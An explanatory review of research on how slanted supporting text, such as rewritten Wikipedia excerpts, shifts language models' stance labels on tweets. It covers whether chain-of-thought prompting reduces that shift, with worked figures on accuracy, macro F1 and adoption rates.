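# Does chain-of-thought prompting protect language models from opinionated context?

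## Stance, supporting material and step-by-step prompting

Stance detection labels a text as in favour of a named target, against it, or neither. Much of the research uses tweets. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, give this one as an example: "The pregnant are more than walking incubators. They have rights too!" The target is the legalization of abortion, and most readers will infer that the author is in favour of it.

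Suppose someone gives the tweet to a language model, a program that answers by continuing the text it receives (the prompt), and adds an encyclopedia excerpt about the target as background. An invented excerpt might read: "Legalization removes the penalties for ending an unborn life. Opponents hold that the unborn have rights which the law must protect, and many countries still restrict the practice." The excerpt is slanted by its wording and by the side it leaves out, though nothing in it is plainly false. A model with this excerpt in its prompt may interpret "They have rights too" as a remark about the unborn and answer "against". That label would be wrong, because the excerpt doesn't change the stance of the tweet's author.

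An obvious remedy is chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step before it answers. Nguyen and Kim (2025) tried it on stance detection in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* and found that it gave little protection. How much that finding matters depends on what "protection" means and how added text may legitimately affect a label.

### What a stance label records

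Stance differs from tone. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding (2025)* gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supportive in stance. Stance also depends on the target. Mohammad and colleagues point out that the correct label for the abortion tweet would be "against" if the target were the pro-life movement. Their third label, "neither", mostly means that the tweet gives no clue to the stance. Annotators found evidence of neutrality in fewer than 1% of tweets, so the researchers gave those the same label.

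At least eight people judged each tweet from its text alone. The researchers set aside the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of the annotators agreed, and in the rest about 82% of individual judgements matched the majority. A label is therefore the reading most people give, which may differ from what the author would say if asked. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared the two for 1,129 people who had answered a survey and shared their Twitter names. Readers of the tweets identified most of the people who held a position, but in a number of cases they also saw positions that the survey answers did not support. People change their minds between a tweet and a survey, and both annotators and respondents make mistakes. Saying that the author fixes a tweet's stance therefore has to mean that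 the stance is the position the author's words express, not everything the author thinks.

Tweets are short and often leave the target unnamed, so researchers began to add background. In *Infusing Knowledge from Wikipedia to Enhance Stance Detection*, He, Mokhberian and Lerman (2022) trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on labelled texts together with Wikipedia summaries of their targets. On newspaper comments about targets absent from the training data, its score rose from 70.1 to 75.3 with the summaries. Some of those targets, such as "b-12" and "2big2fail", are hard to understand without background. The researchers also warned that Wikipedia pages may contain opinions about the targets, and left the problem to later work.

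*Supporting material* here means any text added to the prompt to help the model answer, such as a Wikipedia excerpt or a search summary. Today's large models can use such text without extra training. The material is *stance-laden* when it leans for or against the target, whether openly or through selection and tone. Nguyen and Kim had a model rewrite Wikipedia entries to covertly favour or oppose the target, with the instruction "Be discreet and do not change the factual content."

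### Ways of getting an answer

In *direct answering*, the model gives only its answer. Nguyen and Kim used the instruction "Do not explain. Just provide the stance in a single word."

*Few-shot chain-of-thought* puts worked examples before the question, each with its reasoning written out. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with eight such examples for school mathematics. In an example from the paper, someone starts with 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so they have 5 + 6 = 11. Given such examples, large models wrote similar steps for new problems and solved far more of them. On one-step problems, the gain was tiny or negative.

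*Zero-shot chain-of-thought* uses no examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) opened the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". They then sent the question, the model's reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" back to the model, and took the final answer from what followed. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one arithmetic test but did not improve on commonsense questions.

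Many newer models learned in training to reason before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. This is *trained reasoning*. Some models let the user switch it off, but the flagship models of three leading developers no longer do, according to *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026).

Ariel and colleagues also show that models often reason even when asked to answer directly. They told 29 freely downloadable models never to show their working, and the models still answered at length a third of the time. Many of the long answers to such requests contained real reasoning steps. This makes chain-of-thought look less useful than it is, because some of the direct answers it is compared with also contain reasoning. For one commercial model on competition mathematics, chain-of-thought added 2.7 points over answers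 requested without working, but 16.0 points over answers that the researchers began for the model and cut off after a few words. The problem is probably small in Nguyen and Kim's stance experiments, which accepted only a bare label as a valid direct answer.

### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of texts that the model labels correctly. It overstates a model's ability when one label dominates. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, collected German tweets about Covid-19 measures, of which 80% take neither side. A model that answered "neither" every time would score 80%.

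Macro F1 corrects for this. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and recall is the share of texts with that label that the model finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the plain average over the labels:

macro F1 = (F1 for "favour" + F1 for "against" + F1 for "neither") / 3

A model that always answers "neither" gets an F1 of about 89 on that label and zero on the other two, so its macro F1 is about 30.

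Accuracy and macro F1 can move in opposite directions. When Nguyen and Kim gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, Wikipedia text along with tweets about three American politicians, its accuracy fell by 5.3 points but its macro F1 rose by 12.1. The rise is probably an artefact of the scoring, because the dataset has only two labels and an answer of "neutral" counts as invalid. If invalid answers enter the average as a third label with a score of zero, even a few of them cut macro F1 by a third, and it recovers once the added text leads the model to pick a side. Qwen2.5-14B's scores on the same tweets fit this explanation, since its macro F1 of 54.2 was almost exactly two thirds of its accuracy of 81.7.

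### When context should change an answer

Supporting material can change a stance label for the better. Mohammad and colleagues describe a tweet that mentions Benghazi and includes a hashtag for Jeb Bush but never names its target, Hillary Clinton. A reader who does not know that Clinton was secretary of state during the 2012 attack in Benghazi might well answer "neither". An excerpt that supplies this fact should change the label to "against", but the excerpt's own opinion of Clinton should not affect the label.

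Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. *BASIL (2025)*, a framework for measuring how far models bend to users, adopts the rule as its standard for how new evidence should change a belief. Let H be "the author is in favour" and E be "the excerpt leans against". Then

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Researchers choose the excerpt to fit the target, so the same excerpt would have come with the tweet whatever its author thought. P(E | H) therefore equals P(E), the fraction is 1, and the probability that the author is in favour doesn't change. Since the excerpt's slant carries no information about the author, a rough test is to reverse the slant, keep the facts, and see whether the label changes.

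Information about the author does vary with the author's views. In *ConStance*, Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017) showed human annotators 562 political tweets under six conditions, ranging from the bare tweet to the tweet plus the author's party registration. Adding the author's two previous political tweets improved the labels. A classifier trained on them scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for one trained on labels from the bare tweets. But people also labeled the same tweets differently depending on the context. The majority labels from all six conditions agreed on only 43% of tweets, and the researchers warn that a strong context can outweigh the other signals.

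When a question has no objectively correct answer, a good argument may rightly change a model's view. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave models human-written arguments on 107 contested issues of this kind, including school uniforms. They decline to say how open-minded a model should be, since that depends on the issue and the user's values.

Factual questions lie in between. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish changing an answer under pressure from changing it because of evidence. In one of their examples of pressure, a model correctly calls Brendan Canty a musician, then switches to "poet" when the user asks "are you sure?" In an example of evidence, a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, then corrects itself after reading a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto. A model that resisted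 both would be no improvement, and *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that training a model only to resist ruins its ability to accept correct answers.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, add that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. Good evidence is sometimes misleading, and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. They leave open how much weight a model should give to the many intermediate kinds of support, such as a user's claimed expertise. That problem mostly doesn't arise in stance detection. If the slant of an excerpt changes a label from wrong to right, the gain in accuracy is still due to luck.

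### Why reasoning might protect, and why it might not

A model that answers directly outputs a one-word label, with no written step that separates the tweet from the excerpt. A model that writes out its reasoning can first identify what the tweet's author is claiming, then what the excerpt adds, and then which of the two the question is about. Worked examples could demonstrate that separation. On this view, the drift towards the excerpt is a slip, and written steps should reduce it much as they reduce arithmetic errors.

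However, the model writes its reasoning with the excerpt already in the prompt. Each sentence of the reasoning continues everything before it, including the excerpt's slant, so the model never considers the tweet alone. The answer then builds on that reasoning, as some evidence from Wei and colleagues suggests. When they had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, or give the reasoning only after the answer, performance was about the same as with no reasoning at all. The benefit came from useful steps written before the answer, so a mistaken step such as "the author is defending the rights of the unborn" is likely to carry through to the label.

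Chain-of-thought prompting may also be a poor fit for the task, because it earned its reputation on problems with many steps, and reading the stance of a tweet may take only one or two. The evidence from prompts without supporting material is mixed. Beck and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting scored below direct answering on three of four tweet datasets, with all four models they tried. For one model, macro F1 on American Covid-19 tweets dropped from 65.1 to 55.3. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild (2026)*, where the model must also identify the target, step-by-step prompting raised F1 from 65.1 to 69.3 for one model and from 70.6 to 71.1 for another.

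### Two senses of "protects"

In a hypothetical example, a model given no supporting material has an accuracy of 80% when it answers directly and 95% when it reasons first. Adding a slanted excerpt to the prompt lowers the direct accuracy to 70% and the reasoning accuracy to 78%.

Whether reasoning protected the model depends on what protection means. Reasoning did not reduce the shift when the material was added, since the reasoning score fell by 17 points and the direct score by 10. But with the material present, reasoning still scored 8 points higher than direct answering. A paper's abstract could accurately report either result. The reverse can also happen. A model whose reasoning score fell from 65 to 63 would hardly have shifted, but would still do worse than direct answering at 70.

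Which sense matters depends on the purpose. Someone who has to label a million tweets, with the excerpts already in the prompts, wants the higher final score. Someone who worries that an interested party could edit the encyclopedia to steer the labels needs to know how much the labels shift, which accuracy alone doesn't fully show. If a slanted excerpt turns ten correct labels wrong and ten wrong ones right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty labels have changed. A fair test of reasoning therefore needs scores for direct and step-by-step answers, each with and without the material, and a count of how many answers moved towards the stance the material favours.

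## How stance-laden material shifts answers given without reasoning

Nguyen and Kim tested whether Wikipedia text helps large language models detect stance in tweets, as it had helped small models. In nearly every comparison, the eight models they tested labelled tweets less accurately with the text than without it, and their answers tended to move towards the text's stance.

### Tweets, models and added text

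The tweets come from three English datasets and concern 12 targets. COVID-19-Stance covers Anthony Fauci, face masks, school closures and stay-at-home orders. P-Stance, the only dataset without a "neither" label, covers Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. SemEval 2016 Task 6, which Mohammad and other researchers compiled, covers atheism, climate change, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and abortion.

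The models, all from 2024, were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, two of Meta's Llama models and four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The Llama and Qwen models are small by today's standards, with 3 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training).

Each model labelled the tweets without any added text and then again with each of four texts about the target. Two were a Wikipedia excerpt and a summary that GPT-4o mini wrote after a web search. GPT-4o mini also wrote the other two by rewriting the Wikipedia excerpt to lean discreetly, one for the target and one against it. Nguyen and Kim asked the model to keep the facts in its rewrites, but they don't describe checking that it did.

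Each text depended only on the target, so every tweet about face masks came with the same excerpt. By Bayes' rule, the excerpt therefore doesn't justify shifting an answer towards its slant.

The prompt recommended the text with the words "The following information can be helpful" and, unlike the prompts for step-by-step reasoning, did not warn about slant. The results therefore apply to someone who adds background in good faith. A model might rely less on text it had been told to distrust.

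### The cost in accuracy

Accuracy fell in 91 of the 96 combinations of model, dataset and text, and macro F1 fell in 81. The averages below give equal weight to all 24 pairs of model and dataset.

| Added text | Average change in accuracy (points) | Largest fall in macro F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −4.4 | 15.7 (Llama-3.2-3B, P-Stance) |
| Web search summary | −5.0 | 18.3 (Claude 3 Haiku, COVID-19-Stance) |
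| Wikipedia rewritten against the target | −8.2 | 27.9 (Llama-3.2-3B, SemEval) |
| Wikipedia rewritten in favour of the target | −5.4 | 22.5 (Llama-3.2-3B, P-Stance) |

The hostile rewrite lowered accuracy by almost twice as much on average as the original Wikipedia excerpt, so slant does seem to reduce accuracy. But the original excerpt already lowered it by 4.4 points, and the favourable rewrite lowered it by only one point more. Perhaps the original excerpts are slanted too, or perhaps any page of extra text distracts a model from a short tweet. The experiment didn't include an excerpt about an unrelated subject, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

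The choice of score also affects which rewrite looks more harmful. On SemEval, Llama-3.2-3B lost 16.3 points of accuracy with the hostile rewrite and 22.9 with the favourable one, but it lost more macro F1 with the hostile rewrite (27.9 points) than with the favourable one (18.0). This is probably because 57% of the SemEval test tweets are against their target, so a model that drifts towards "against" will still be right fairly often. It will miss most of the tweets with other labels, however, and this lowers macro F1 sharply because that score gives every label equal weight.

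Larger models in a family lost less accuracy. Averaged over all datasets and texts, the 3-billion-parameter Llama lost 14.2 points and the 8-billion-parameter one lost 6.8. The loss shrank from 4.8 points for the smallest Qwen model to 1.9 for the largest. This gives some reason to expect smaller losses from today's much larger models. But GPT-4o mini lost 6.2 points and Claude 3 Haiku lost 6.7, more than any of the Qwen models, so size can't be the whole explanation.

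Nguyen and Kim ran each test once, and some of the changes are tiny. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on COVID-19-Stance fell by 0.2 points with Wikipedia text, or about two tweets out of 800. The consistency of the falls in accuracy is stronger evidence than any single figure.

### Why macro F1 sometimes rose

All 15 rises in macro F1 occurred on P-Stance, where accuracy fell every time. This fits the explanation that, on that dataset, invalid "neutral" answers about a politician lower the macro F1 for that politician by about a third.

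The published scores allow a check, because Nguyen and Kim average macro F1 over the three politicians. The ratio of macro F1 to accuracy should be roughly 6/9 if a model gives invalid answers about all three politicians, 7/9 for two, 8/9 for one, and 1 for none. Without added text, each of the eight models has a ratio within 0.02 of one of these values. A ratio picked at random between 6/9 and 1 would come that close only about a third of the time.

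Llama-3.1-8B had a ratio of 0.77 without added text, close to 7/9, and 0.98 with the Wikipedia excerpt, so the model probably stopped giving invalid answers when it had the excerpt. Nguyen and Kim don't explain the rises. This explanation is an inference from their table, but it fits the figures well.

The same artefact can exaggerate a loss. With plain Wikipedia text, the largest fall in macro F1 was 15.7 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on P-Stance, while accuracy fell by 12.6 points. Leaving out P-Stance would hardly change the overall picture, though, because the same model lost 14.9 points of macro F1 on COVID-19-Stance, where "neither" is a valid answer.

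### Counting the answers that move

A model's accuracy can fall because it adopted the stance of the text or because the text merely distracted it, in which case it would make mistakes in every direction. Nguyen and Kim defined two rates to find out which way the answers moved.

Let M(x) be the model's label for tweet x without the text, M(x | t) its label with text t in the prompt, and g(x) the correct label. Let s be the label that the model gives to the text itself when asked for the text's stance on the target. P stands for the share of tweets about the target that meet a condition. Then

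net adoption rate = P(M(x | t) = s) − P(M(x) = s)

harmful adoption rate = P(M(x | t) = s, M(x) ≠ s, g(x) ≠ s) − P(M(x | t) = s, M(x) ≠ s, g(x) = s)

In a hypothetical example, a model labels 100 tweets about face masks and classifies the excerpt as against masks. It labels 40 tweets "against" without the excerpt and 52 with it, because 15 tweets switch to "against" and 3 switch away. The net adoption rate is 0.52 − 0.40 = +0.12. Of the 15 tweets that switched to "against", 11 are now labeled incorrectly and 4 correctly, so the harmful adoption rate is 0.11 − 0.04 = +0.07.

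The harmful rate can overstate the damage when there are three labels, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier answer was right. Suppose that 5 of the 11 tweets take neither side and that the model had wrongly labelled them "favour" before. The switches to "against" then made 6 correct answers wrong and corrected 4 wrong ones, a net loss of 2 correct answers instead of 7. The rate also leaves out the 3 tweets that switched away.

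One would expect a positive harmful rate if the excerpt's slant is unrelated to the tweet authors' views. A fairly accurate model already labels most anti-mask tweets "against", so most of the tweets it newly switches to that label will be mislabeled. If the excerpts had mainly supplied facts that the model lacked, more of the switches should have been corrections.

Nguyen and Kim measured both rates for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The average net adoption rate was positive in 11 of the 12 pairs of model and dataset. They repeated the analysis with sentiment, counting a move to "favour" as adopting a positive tone and a move to "against" as adopting a negative one. The resulting rate was positive in 10 of the 12 pairs. The average harmful rate was positive for every model and dataset.

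This is good evidence that answers drift towards the text, but some of the measured adoption could be a move towards neutrality, which is a different problem from adopting an opinion. On two of the datasets, a model may judge an excerpt to be neutral, in which case s is "neither" and extra "neither" answers count as adoption. The rates would be easier to interpret if the paper reported them separately for the two slanted rewrites. A count of the labels that change between the two rewrites would be even better.

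Length doesn't explain the losses. Nguyen and Kim found no correlation between the length of a text and the change in performance, although longer texts did go with more "favour" answers, which they don't explain. Beck and colleagues added up to ten other tweets by the same author to the prompt. Where this lowered the score, even the shortest additions usually did so. Both results count against the idea that a model simply loses track of the tweet in a long prompt, though neither rules out some distraction from the presence of extra text.

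### A small trained model that hardly reacts

Nguyen and Kim also ran WS-BERT, the small model that He and colleagues had trained with Wikipedia summaries. Adding text changed its scores by between −2.5 and +1.1 points, and the text's slant made almost no difference. On P-Stance, accuracy rose by 1.0 point whether the added text was the plain excerpt, the hostile rewrite or the favourable one.

The design of WS-BERT helps explain this. In the version for tweets, one network processes the tweet and the name of the target, and a second processes the Wikipedia text. Each produces a list of numbers, and a final layer combines the two lists into a label. The first network never receives the Wikipedia text, so a slanted phrase in that text can't change how the network represents the tweet. A large language model lacks this separation because the tweet and the excerpt are in the same prompt.

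Training also affects how much the added text influences a model. When labelled tweets about a target are available, He and colleagues train a separate model for that target. All its training tweets come with the same Wikipedia text, which can't help the model tell favourable tweets from hostile ones, so training does little to make the model use it. For their thousands of newspaper targets, an automatic search sometimes fetched the wrong page, but He and colleagues argue that a model trained with such noise learns to cope with it.

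But a model that ignores the text also gains little from it. With a separate model for each target, adding Wikipedia text raised the average macro F1 from 82.1 to 82.8 on P-Stance and from 83.0 to 84.4 on COVID-19-Stance. The text helped more when models were trained on tweets about one politician and tested on another. The average then rose from 62.5 to 68.3, and the score for training on Trump and testing on Biden rose from 52.2 to 68.3. Neither paper tested whether slanted text does more harm in that setting, where the model relies on the text more.

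So the two sets of results don't conflict. He and colleagues showed that a model can learn to use background from labelled examples, while Nguyen and Kim gave the background to models that had received no such training. (When they did train two of the large models on tweets with added text, the losses shrank.)

### Arguments on contested questions

On a contested question, where the model gives a view of its own, one-sided material can produce much larger shifts.

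In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five models 30 historical, political and religious questions and required answers of one or a few words. One question was whether the Great Schism, the medieval split between the Eastern and Western churches, was a good religious event. Some prompts included three to seven short arguments for one side, such as that the schism allowed distinct Christian traditions to develop. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the majority answer counted.

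When the arguments came as a plain paragraph, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, went from answering "yes" on 13% of questions to 60%. Llama 3.3 70B went from 10% to 43%, and Mistral 7B from 0% to 10%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to reason before it answers, so its results may not count as direct answering. The share of answers that agreed with the arguments never fell in any format or wording, but in most settings, most answers did not change.

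The wording of the question had a large effect. When the prompt stated that the schism was a good event, added "Right?" and required a yes or no answer, the models almost never took a side, with or without arguments. When the question was "Do you agree?" instead, the arguments did change answers.

The paragraph format is a flawed test of arguments because it ends by stating the conclusion ("Then, the Great Schism was a good religious event"), which a model might simply repeat. As a control, Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones from another question, either in the same class (such as religion) or in a different class. With arguments from the same class, the rise in "yes" answers for gpt-oss-120b shrank from 47 points to 7, and for Llama 3.3 70B a rise of 33 points became a fall of 3. If the altered prompts still contained the conclusion, as seems likely, then stating it had little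 effect on these models, and the relevant arguments caused most of the original rise.

Cisneros-Velarde concludes that switching the arguments consistently weakens the effect, but the detailed results include exceptions. For Mistral 7B, "I agree" answers rose by 53 points whether the arguments were relevant or came from another question in the same class. For Gemma 3 4B, they rose by 40 points in both cases in one format. Arguments from a different class cut these rises to 0 and 17 points. Small models may respond to any apparent argument for "yes" on a roughly similar subject. But the exceptions match the figures for relevant arguments to two decimal places, so a copying error is also possible.

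Triedman and Shmatikov used longer, human-written arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They worded each question neutrally, asked the model to choose between two positions, and supplied arguments that were all on one side, split three to one, or evenly balanced. They tested five models on all 107 issues and four more on the ten issues that most divided the first five.

Some of the shifts were nearly total. When asked whether historic statues should come down, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its answers evenly if it was given no arguments. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for removal, and opposed it 97% of the time when given only arguments against. A single dissenting argument could undo much of this effect. Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, when all the arguments were against it, but only 7% of the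 time when one argument in favour was added.

Other answers barely changed. In 39% of model-issue pairs, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time without any arguments, and every model tested on the full set kept its answers on some issues even when given one-sided arguments. A few answers shifted in the opposite direction from the arguments, as when arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12 points more likely to support a ban. Arguments also affected whether Claude Opus 4 answered at all. It declined to take a position on gun control in 83% of trials without arguments, but rarely declined when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones.

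These shifts aren't necessarily mistakes, since a person who had read only the case for removing statues might also favour removal. The tweet experiments are a better test of error. They also involve subtler text, because an encyclopedia entry with a discreet slant isn't framed as an argument.

### Added context that helps

Other studies have found that added context improves stance detection, sometimes on the same tweets. The most direct contrast with Nguyen and Kim comes from Beck and colleagues, who had GPT-4o mini write a description of each target that reads like a definition and is at most about 150 words long. For face masks, it wrote that people wear them over the nose and mouth, mainly to reduce the spread of infections.

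The descriptions raised macro F1, averaged over four models, in seven of eight settings. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-32B. On SemEval, its macro F1 fell by 1.8 points with Nguyen and Kim's Wikipedia excerpts and rose by 6.2 with the descriptions. On COVID-19-Stance, it fell by 3.8 points with the excerpts and rose by 1.8 with the descriptions.

The difference may arise because a description that mostly identifies the target leaves less room for opinion than an encyclopedia excerpt does. But the studies also differ in other ways. Beck and colleagues restricted the model's output to valid labels, worded the prompt differently, and could use only the roughly one fifth of the tweets whose authors' details were still available. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of text under the same conditions.

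Even the descriptions that raised the overall score made some answers wrong. With a description in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B (which also reasons before it answers) corrected 125 of its labels on COVID-19-Stance but got 65 wrong that it had previously got right.

Beck and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini for background on each individual tweet and told it not to interpret the tweet. Adding this background lowered the average score in all eight settings, even though it should have been more useful than a general description. They suspected that the background contained opinions, so they searched it for words such as "criticises" or "endorses". On the three datasets that aren't about company mergers, between 40% and 49% of the background texts contained such language.

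For GPT-OSS-20B on COVID-19-Stance, background containing stance-laden words raised macro F1 by 0.7 points, while background without them raised it by 4.8. On SemEval, background with these words lowered the score by 0.8 points, and background without them raised it by 3.5. These results partly support the idea that stance-laden text does the harm. However, the SemEval difference reversed when the prompt also contained labelled examples, and on the German tweets even background without stance-laden words lowered the score.

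Several recent systems process the background before they use it. *MSME* (2025) retrieves information about the target, keeps the most relevant facts and combines them with separate analyses of the labels and of rhetoric such as irony. It achieved the best results to date on three public datasets. *MPVStance* uses retrieved text in a five-step procedure that checks an answer for factual accuracy, logic and relevance. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier method that combines Wikipedia background with step-by-step reasoning, then trains a second model on the resulting explanations. These systems show that background can be part of a successful method, but because each adds filtering, checking or training, they don't show that a raw excerpt helps a model that answers directly.

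The largest gains came from information about the author. Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, asked seven models whether posts on an American political forum came from someone on the left or the right. The correct answer was the affiliation each author had declared there. Accuracy ranged from 34.0% to 42.5% with the post alone, and from 53.5% to 74.0% with a profile a model had written from the author's other posts. The gains ranged from 17.5 to 38.5 points.

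Part of that gain probably comes from the answer format. The prompt allowed "unknown" as well as left and right, but "unknown" was never correct. This could explain why scores were near 40%, when guessing between left and right should be correct about half the time. A profile would give the model a reason to choose a side rather than answer "unknown".

The profile includes a judgement of whether the author leans left or right, based on what that person wrote elsewhere. That judgement is evidence about the author, so a model that adopts the profile's stance is mostly doing what it should.

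Even so, information about the author doesn't always help a model identify the stance of a single tweet. When Beck and colleagues supplied other tweets by the same person, the average score rose on COVID-19-Stance but not on SemEval or on the tweets about mergers. On COVID-19-Stance, more than 90% of the newly wrong answers assigned the tweet a side, although about a third of the dataset's tweets take neither. People also depart from their usual views. Beck and colleagues give the example of a user whose biography supports vaccination but who tweets against a particular vaccine. The forum study can't detect such errors because it scores every post by its author's declared affiliation.

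## Zero-shot and few-shot chain-of-thought tested on stance-laden material

Nguyen and Kim also tested whether step-by-step reasoning prevents the drops in scores they had found with direct answering. They used the same tweets and the same four kinds of added text, and the added text still lowered scores in most cases. But the reasoning prompts also differed from the direct prompt in other ways, which limits what we can conclude from the result about reasoning itself.

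### The two prompts

The experiment covered four of the eight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

In the zero-shot prompt, Nguyen and Kim give the model a tweet and ask for the tweet's stance towards the target. They introduce the added text with the instruction "Integrate the following external information and do NOT automatically adopt the stance of it", then list the permitted labels. They begin the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", the phrase from Kojima and colleagues, and the model continues with its reasoning.

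A second request, also modelled on Kojima and colleagues, extracts the answer by ending with the words "Therefore, among FAVOR, AGAINST, and NONE, the final answer is". A program then takes the first label that follows. The tweets about politicians have no NONE label, so for them the closing words list only FAVOR and AGAINST.

The few-shot prompt adds one example tweet for each label, which makes two examples for the politicians and three for the other targets. Each example repeats the question, the instruction and the added text, then gives reasoning that Nguyen and Kim wrote by hand. They wrote separate reasoning for each target and each kind of added text, and for prompts without added text. With nine three-label targets, three two-label targets and five conditions, that makes 165 pieces of reasoning.

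The examples in this design also show that the excerpt's stance doesn't determine the label, and they would do so even without written reasoning. Suppose the excerpt leans against face masks. The model reads it first beside a tweet that supports masks, then beside one that opposes them, then beside one that takes neither side, and the correct answer is different each time.

When no text is added, both prompts omit the sentence that introduces the text and warns about its stance. Each reported change is the difference in results between a prompt with the text and the same kind of prompt without it.

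### How far the scores still fell

Nguyen and Kim tested four models on three datasets with two prompts, which gave 24 results, each averaged over the four kinds of text. They plot the results in a chart and give exact figures for two. The largest average drop in macro F1 was 16.7 points with zero-shot reasoning, for Claude 3 Haiku on the Covid-19 tweets, and 9.5 points with few-shot reasoning, for GPT-4o mini on the same tweets. Nguyen and Kim conclude that chain-of-thought prompting is "of little benefit".

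The paper doesn't give matching averages for direct answering, but they can be calculated from its main table. Each one averages four falls in macro F1: those with the Wikipedia excerpt, the web summary, the hostile rewrite and the favourable rewrite.

Claude 3 Haiku: (9.0 + 18.3 + 16.9 + 12.4) / 4 = 56.6 / 4 ≈ 14.2

GPT-4o mini: (9.4 + 11.8 + 14.9 + 12.3) / 4 = 48.4 / 4 = 12.1

The largest few-shot fall in the experiment was 9.5 points, so Claude 3 Haiku's few-shot fall was at most that. Likewise, the largest fall with zero-shot reasoning was 16.7 points, so GPT-4o mini's was no larger.

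| Average fall in macro F1, Covid-19 tweets (points) | Direct answering | Zero-shot reasoning | Few-shot reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14.2 | 16.7 | at most 9.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.1 | at most 16.7 | 9.5 |

Zero-shot reasoning did not protect Claude 3 Haiku on these tweets. The added text lowered its score by 2.5 points more with reasoning than with direct answers, though that difference could be chance. If changing the prompt affects whether the answer is right for a fifth of the 800 test tweets, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.6 points, and macro F1 probably varies at least as much.

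Few-shot reasoning looks better, as it reduced the fall by at least 4.7 points for Claude 3 Haiku and by 2.6 for GPT-4o mini. "Little benefit" may therefore understate the few-shot results, although a loss of 9.5 points is still large.

The 16.7 and 9.5 figures come from different models, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of worked examples. For Claude 3 Haiku, the upper limit does imply that the few-shot fall was at least 7.2 points smaller than the zero-shot fall. But zero-shot reasoning did worst in this case out of the twelve, so the gap is probably larger than usual. For GPT-4o mini, the published figures don't show which reasoning prompt had the smaller fall.

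Direct answering lost more than 9.5 points on average only in the two combinations of model and dataset shown in the table. In the other ten it lost 9.4 points or less, or gained, so an upper limit of 9.5 can't show whether few-shot reasoning improved on it. Results for the tweets about politicians are especially hard to compare because some models probably gave invalid "neutral" answers when answering directly, which distorts macro F1. The extraction request discourages such answers by naming only two labels.

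A smaller fall also doesn't guarantee a higher final score. With direct answering, Claude 3 Haiku's macro F1 was 63.7 without added text and averaged about 49.6 with it. Zero-shot reasoning lost 16.7 points, so it would have had to start above 66 to end up above direct answering. Few-shot reasoning would certainly have ended up higher if it had started above 59.

### What changed besides the reasoning

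The direct prompt recommended the added text as helpful, whereas the reasoning prompts warned against automatically adopting its stance. Any difference in results could therefore come from the reasoning, the warning or both.

A warning can have an effect of its own. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, 210 contested questions and supplied documents from a collection to which they had added factual but one-sided material. A second model scored each answer as +1 for supporting the proposition, −1 for opposing it and 0 for neither. At the highest concentration of supporting documents, the average score fell from +0.373 to +0.256 when the prompt warned that the documents might be unbalanced and asked the model to weigh the best evidence on both sides. With opposing documents, the warning moved the average only from −0.325 to −0.291.

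In the four settings Yang and colleagues tested this way, the warning removed 8% to 44% of the slant. They give no margins of error for these scores, and the smallest changes may be noise, but the larger ones are big enough that a warning could account for much of the few-shot improvement in the stance experiment.

The two warnings give the model different instructions, though. Weighing both sides makes sense when the model is forming a view on a contested question, but a tweet's label depends on what its author expresses, not on how strong the arguments for masks are. Nguyen and Kim's instruction fits the task better but is ambiguous. It tells the model not to adopt the text's stance *automatically* but also to "integrate" the text, which may lead some models to give the text more weight. It would be clearer to tell the model that the excerpt may help identify people and events but is not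 evidence of the tweet author's opinion.

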